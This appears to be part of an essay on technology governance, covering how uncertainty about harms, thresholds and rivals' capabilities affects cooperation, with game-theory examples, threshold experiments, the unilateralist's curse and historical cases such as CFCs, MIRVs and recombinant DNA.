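In the earlier example, irrevocable adoption was worth 2 to an actor and waiting was worth 7, because the actor would learn in the meantime whether the technology was harmful. Now suppose that actor, A, has a rival with the same choice. An actor that adopts alone gets 2 plus a gain of h from its head start. One that waits alone gets 1, because its rival has taken the market. These numbers are also only illustrative. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first.

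| | B waits | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 7, 7 | 1, 2 + h |
| A adopts | 2 + h, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by waiting, so it should adopt too. If B waits, A gets 2 + h by adopting and 7 by waiting. When h is above 5, A does better by adopting whatever B does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When h is below 5, they are in a stag hunt, and A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to wait. A should wait if it puts that probability above one third when h is 3, or above one half when h is 4.

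The game they are in also depends on what they believe about the harm. Suppose A puts the probability of harm at 0.1 instead of 0.3. It then values adopting at 20 − 6 = 14 and waiting at 9, so it would adopt even without a rival. At a probability of 0.2, adopting and waiting would both be worth 8. B still puts the probability at 0.3 and would prefer that both wait. But once A has adopted, adopting is worth 2 to B and waiting is worth 1, so B adopts too, even though it thinks both should have waited.

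A would need evidence about the harm. Assurance about B's intentions would not help, because A isn't worried about B. Real disagreements can be much larger than this one. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites forecasts of the worst risks from AI in which the 75th-percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

When there is a rival, even an error too small to change what an actor would do alone can be enough to start a race. If both actors put the probability of harm at q, they are in a prisoner's dilemma when the head-start gain, h, is more than 50q − 10. If h is 3, two actors who put q at 0.3 are in a stag hunt, but two who put it at 0.25 are in a prisoner's dilemma. Without a rival, either of the actors in the second pair would still have waited.

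### Knowing how bad, and knowing where

People facing a possible catastrophe may not know how much damage it would do, or how far they can go before they set it off. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have found that these two kinds of ignorance affect cooperation very differently.

A group may need to make a joint effort to stay on the safe side of a threshold. If everybody knows exactly how much effort is enough, each member knows that falling short will bring on disaster. In that case, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Experiments with groups of ten in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) largely supported this. Groups cooperated well when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed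 when they didn't know where the threshold was.

Two years later, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to undermine collective action. They put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. For every chip contributed, each member of the group received €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the students announced how much they intended to give, without being bound by it. Ten groups played each version of the game.

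| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups certain to avoid it | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second version, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. In the third, the groups that were not certain to escape had no chance. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break at about this point. Suppose the others have given enough that the group will be completely safe if one last player gives her share. If she holds back one expensive chip, she saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have earned her, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, holding back raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points,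 which costs her €1.50 on average. If the range is 20 chips wide, it costs her only €0.75, so she holds back, and everybody else has the same reason to. The break comes at a range of 15/0.95, or just under 16 chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. When the players know the threshold, one missing chip causes the whole loss, and it hardly matters to a player who would save €0.95 by withholding that chip whether the loss is €12 or €18.

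The later study's results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 and are probably the same data, so it doesn't replicate the earlier study. However, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found a similar pattern in a different game. They gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and had them play in groups of six over ten rounds. A group that contributed too little by the end lost 90 per cent of whatever its members had left. The players' average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 per cent when they knew that the target was $120, but 42 per cent when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

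Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better science could rescue cooperation if it arrived late. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help, as those groups had a 38 per cent chance of success, compared with 42 per cent for groups that received no warning. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent. With only ten groups in each version, that increase could be luck, though players clearly gave more after the precise warning than players who received none. Earlier experiments that they cite also found that people contribute more towards an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold at all, so even a vague warning of catastrophe seems better than none.

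These results apply to some technologies much better than others. They fit harms that build up from everybody's use, as with CFCs or perhaps antibiotics. For these, finding out where the danger begins may help an agreement more than finding out how bad it would be. The results don't fit a mirror bacterium, which a single laboratory could release however much everyone else had contributed to safety. They also don't fit most harms of the car, which increase with every mile driven and have no obvious point of no return. In addition, the players were strangers with only a few euros or dollars at stake, and they could not punish one another.

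When nobody can locate a threshold, governments can partly compensate by punishing one another. Barrett and Dannenberg give the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as a good example. Governments can also choose a line of their own, like the limits on AI that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2026. A chosen line can be as clear as a known threshold, but crossing it doesn't in itself cause a disaster, so somebody has to penalize the companies that do.

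### One mistake is enough

Cooperation can fail even when everyone is unselfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this happens when any member of a group can act alone, so that one member's misjudgment is enough to cause harm. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous organism safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

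Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though plenty of people could have introduced them. In 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If a treaty takes effect only when all five governments ratify it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 per cent. A single misjudgment can therefore block an agreement to restrain a dangerous technology, as well as release the technology itself.

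Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members of a group could share their evidence, allow for the likelihood that whoever is keenest to act is overestimating the benefits, or defer to the group. If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, they would release the organism less than 1 per cent of the time. This figure holds only if their mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty study, they will be wrong together 10 per cent of the time and a vote won't help. Coordination can correct errors that are scattered among the actors, but a vote of chemists in 1935 would not have stopped CFCs, because none of them knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

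The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their peers have often done the world a great service, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies put so much pressure on people to conform that a bias towards acting alone may have brought matters closer to the right balance. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't apply to all agents, because an actor who notices that several capable others have held back can treat this as evidence and hold back too.

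Both objections are fair, but they are weaker for technologies that nobody can withdraw after release. Ellsberg's critics could answer him in the newspapers, whereas Australians had no way to remove the rabbits. An actor can also learn from others' restraint only if it knows that they exist and could have acted, and secrecy often prevents it from knowing this.

### When ignorance helps

Ignorance about who will benefit from a technology can make agreement easier. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People who don't know how a rule will affect them have a selfish reason to choose a fair one. The political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to treaties.

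Suppose two states are about to race for a technology. Without rules, the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 4. Shared limits would give each state 4. A state that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects to gain 2 from the race, so it accepts the limits. If it thinks its chance is above two-thirds, it prefers to race.

In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty under which no state could claim the Moon. Neither superpower could be sure whose astronauts would land first. They also had little use for the Moon as territory, so the case is limited evidence that uncertainty helps states agree. With MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads, there was no such uncertainty. Nixon and Kissinger knew that the United States was ahead, and they didn't want to give up the lead.

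The veil works only if states recognize how little they know. If two states each believe they are 70 per cent likely to win, both will refuse the limits, although they can't both be right. The veil also tends to lift with time. As people learn more about a technology, they usually learn who is good at it, and those actors then have a reason to resist rules that would have suited them earlier. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for more knowledge before negotiating, because states may learn who stands to lose by the rules at the same time as they learn what the rules should be.

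Ignorance about who is ahead can make a race itself safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that could see how close their rivals were often took more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, asked whether this still holds when luck plays a part. In their model two states trade safety for performance as before, but the better performer doesn't always win. State i, with performance k_i, beats state j with probability

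e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose a state gains a performance lead of 0.2 by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. It then wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. The more decisive the race, the more tempting it is to cut corners, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disaster usually becomes more likely as m rises.

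Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare what happens when states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability, for much the same reason as in the earlier model. When all capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are level cut safety drastically. In the example the researchers plot, the danger from level rivals outweighs the benefit from distant ones only when m is above about 6. So the earlier warning against openness seems to apply mainly to decisive races between bitter enemies.

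The historical illustrations fit the model, but not very closely. Eisenhower had given America's satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced it. But its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up, so openness might not have started a race there either.

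### Using one strength to cover the other weakness

A strong regulator can do a good deal without knowing what will go wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator who doesn't know what, if anything, a developer will discover about its own technology, and they look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

In the model's worst case, no disaster occurs, and each step without one makes the developer just confident enough to take another. The regulator would have stopped earlier on the same evidence, because it counts harms to other people that the developer ignores. Under a simple tax on development, the developer can continue until the expected harm is enormous. The best policy in the model is to charge a fixed fee, leave the developer free up to a hard limit and stop it there. A regulator that is also learning can move the limit, but should do so only in response to its own evidence.

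This approach requires very little foresight and resembles what Morone and Woodhouse recommended for recombinant DNA. But the model has only one regulator and one developer, with no foreign rival. A hard limit in one country is much less useful if the developer can exceed it in another.

Sharing knowledge can also secure restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this, since it promises states that give up nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy. Such a bargain can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose something if it ended.

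Such arrangements become harder as the number of actors grows. *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?* (Kusnezov and Jones, 2017) argues that the two limits may merge for cheap and widely available technologies, such as hacking tools and gene editing. In its model, players tend to repeat whatever has paid off in the past. Their behaviour settles down only if the strength of this tendency, β, is less than roughly α/√p, where α is the rate at which they forget the past and p is the number of players. With 4 players, β can be up to half of α. With 10,000 players, it can be only a hundredth of α, so nearly everyone would have to ignore what had worked before. The paper draws on *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016), which found that the range of conditions under which behaviour settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players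 grows without limit.

If behaviour never settles, nobody can predict what effect a rule will have, and nobody has a lasting reason to keep it. As Mark Buchanan explains in *How technology may be getting out of control*, players can find rules that nobody wants to break only if they understand the consequences of their own and others' actions.

Kusnezov and Jones overstate the result when they write that such games may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has one, but players who learn in this way don't reach it. The payoffs in Sanders and colleagues' games are also random, while governments write laws to change payoffs. A government can sometimes also reduce the number of players that matter, as Congress did with online gambling. The argument is a good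 reason not to copy nuclear treaties for gene-editing kits, but it doesn't show that nothing else would work.

### How rivalry makes prediction worse

Rivals keep their work secret, so fewer people can check it for mistakes. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Because the design was secret, outside physicists couldn't check that assumption, though they might have missed the error too.

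When rivals test a technology secretly and in haste, they may learn less by waiting, which can also make their rivalry harder to end. The two rivals with a head-start gain of 3 were in a stag hunt because waiting together was worth 7 and adopting alone was worth 5. That value of 7 depends on their being certain to learn whether the technology is harmful. If rushed and secret testing leaves only a 50 per cent chance of learning this, waiting together is worth 3.5, because an actor that has learned nothing declines the technology and gets 0. Adopting alone still brings 5, so the rivals are now in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of learning falls below two-sevenths, waiting together is worth less than the 2 they get from adopting together, so an agreement to wait would leave both worse off.

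Rivals also deceive one another. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to win concessions, but the boast fed the mistaken American belief in a missile gap. Honest caution can mislead too. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side regards as reasonable hedging may look like aggression to the other.

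Research that makes a technology safer can lose some of its effect in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Even when people discover a harm, rivalry makes it harder to act on the discovery. A reversible trial might be worth 15.5 to an actor that would lose 5 by abandoning the technology. If abandoning it while a rival keeps it would lose the actor a further 40 in position, the trial is worth only 3.5, which is less than the 7 from waiting. Danzig's report for CNAS uses the insecurity of digital systems to warn that once armed forces depend on a technology, it is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to regain control that they could have designed in at the start. Correction after adoption, which is supposed to make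 up for poor foresight, is therefore least reliable between rivals.

Finally, a confident forecast of a technology's value can start a race. In 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb was possible and had stopped publishing. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4 per cent of America's national income. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to growing certainty, though America's entry into the war must explain much of it. Fear of a German bomb mattered too. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to support research on fission, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

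Better foresight can therefore help or hinder coordination. Rivals who learn more about a technology's harms, and especially about where the danger begins, have more reason to hold back. They may have less reason to hold back if they learn more about its military or commercial value, or discover that they are evenly matched.

### Where control has failed

In the cases in the table below, control sometimes succeeded even though people hadn't foreseen the danger or couldn't act together. It also sometimes failed when the two limits weren't both severe.

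| | Coordination fairly easy | Coordination hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Main danger foreseen** | CFCs after 1987: success. Leaded petrol in the United States: failure for about fifty years | MIRVs: failure. Antibiotic resistance: mostly failure. Spread of nuclear weapons: partial success |
| **Main danger unforeseen or very uncertain** | Recombinant DNA: success so far. Smog in Los Angeles: failure until after the 1950s | Machine guns before 1914: failure. Speed of AI progress since 2023: undecided |

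The placements are rough, and someone else might move a few. CFCs, for example, would have belonged on the right of the table in 1980, before governments had built the arrangements that made coordination easier. The table also can't show how often control fails in each corner, because well-known cases are a poor sample. But one clear case of successful control in a corner counts against a claim that control always fails there.

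Recombinant DNA and smog both involved a danger that nobody understood well. The biologists suspected that there might be a danger, so they could pause their work and investigate, but nobody had a reason to stop what was causing smog because nobody suspected it. People who know that they don't understand a risk can take precautions, as long as they can also act together.

In the top right corner, MIRVs and the spread of nuclear weapons were both dangers that experts understood but that set states against one another. The two superpowers agreed about proliferation and could put pressure on smaller states, but nobody could put pressure on the superpowers over MIRVs. Poor coordination is easier to overcome when the few actors who matter most want the same thing.

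The bottom right corner is the worst position, as the fate of the European armies of 1914 would suggest. AI belongs there only with respect to how fast it progresses, not the general kind of harm it may cause.

Leaded petrol, in the top left corner, is the hardest case for the whole argument. It stayed on sale for so long mainly because of the influence of the companies that sold it, not because of poor foresight or rivalry between states.
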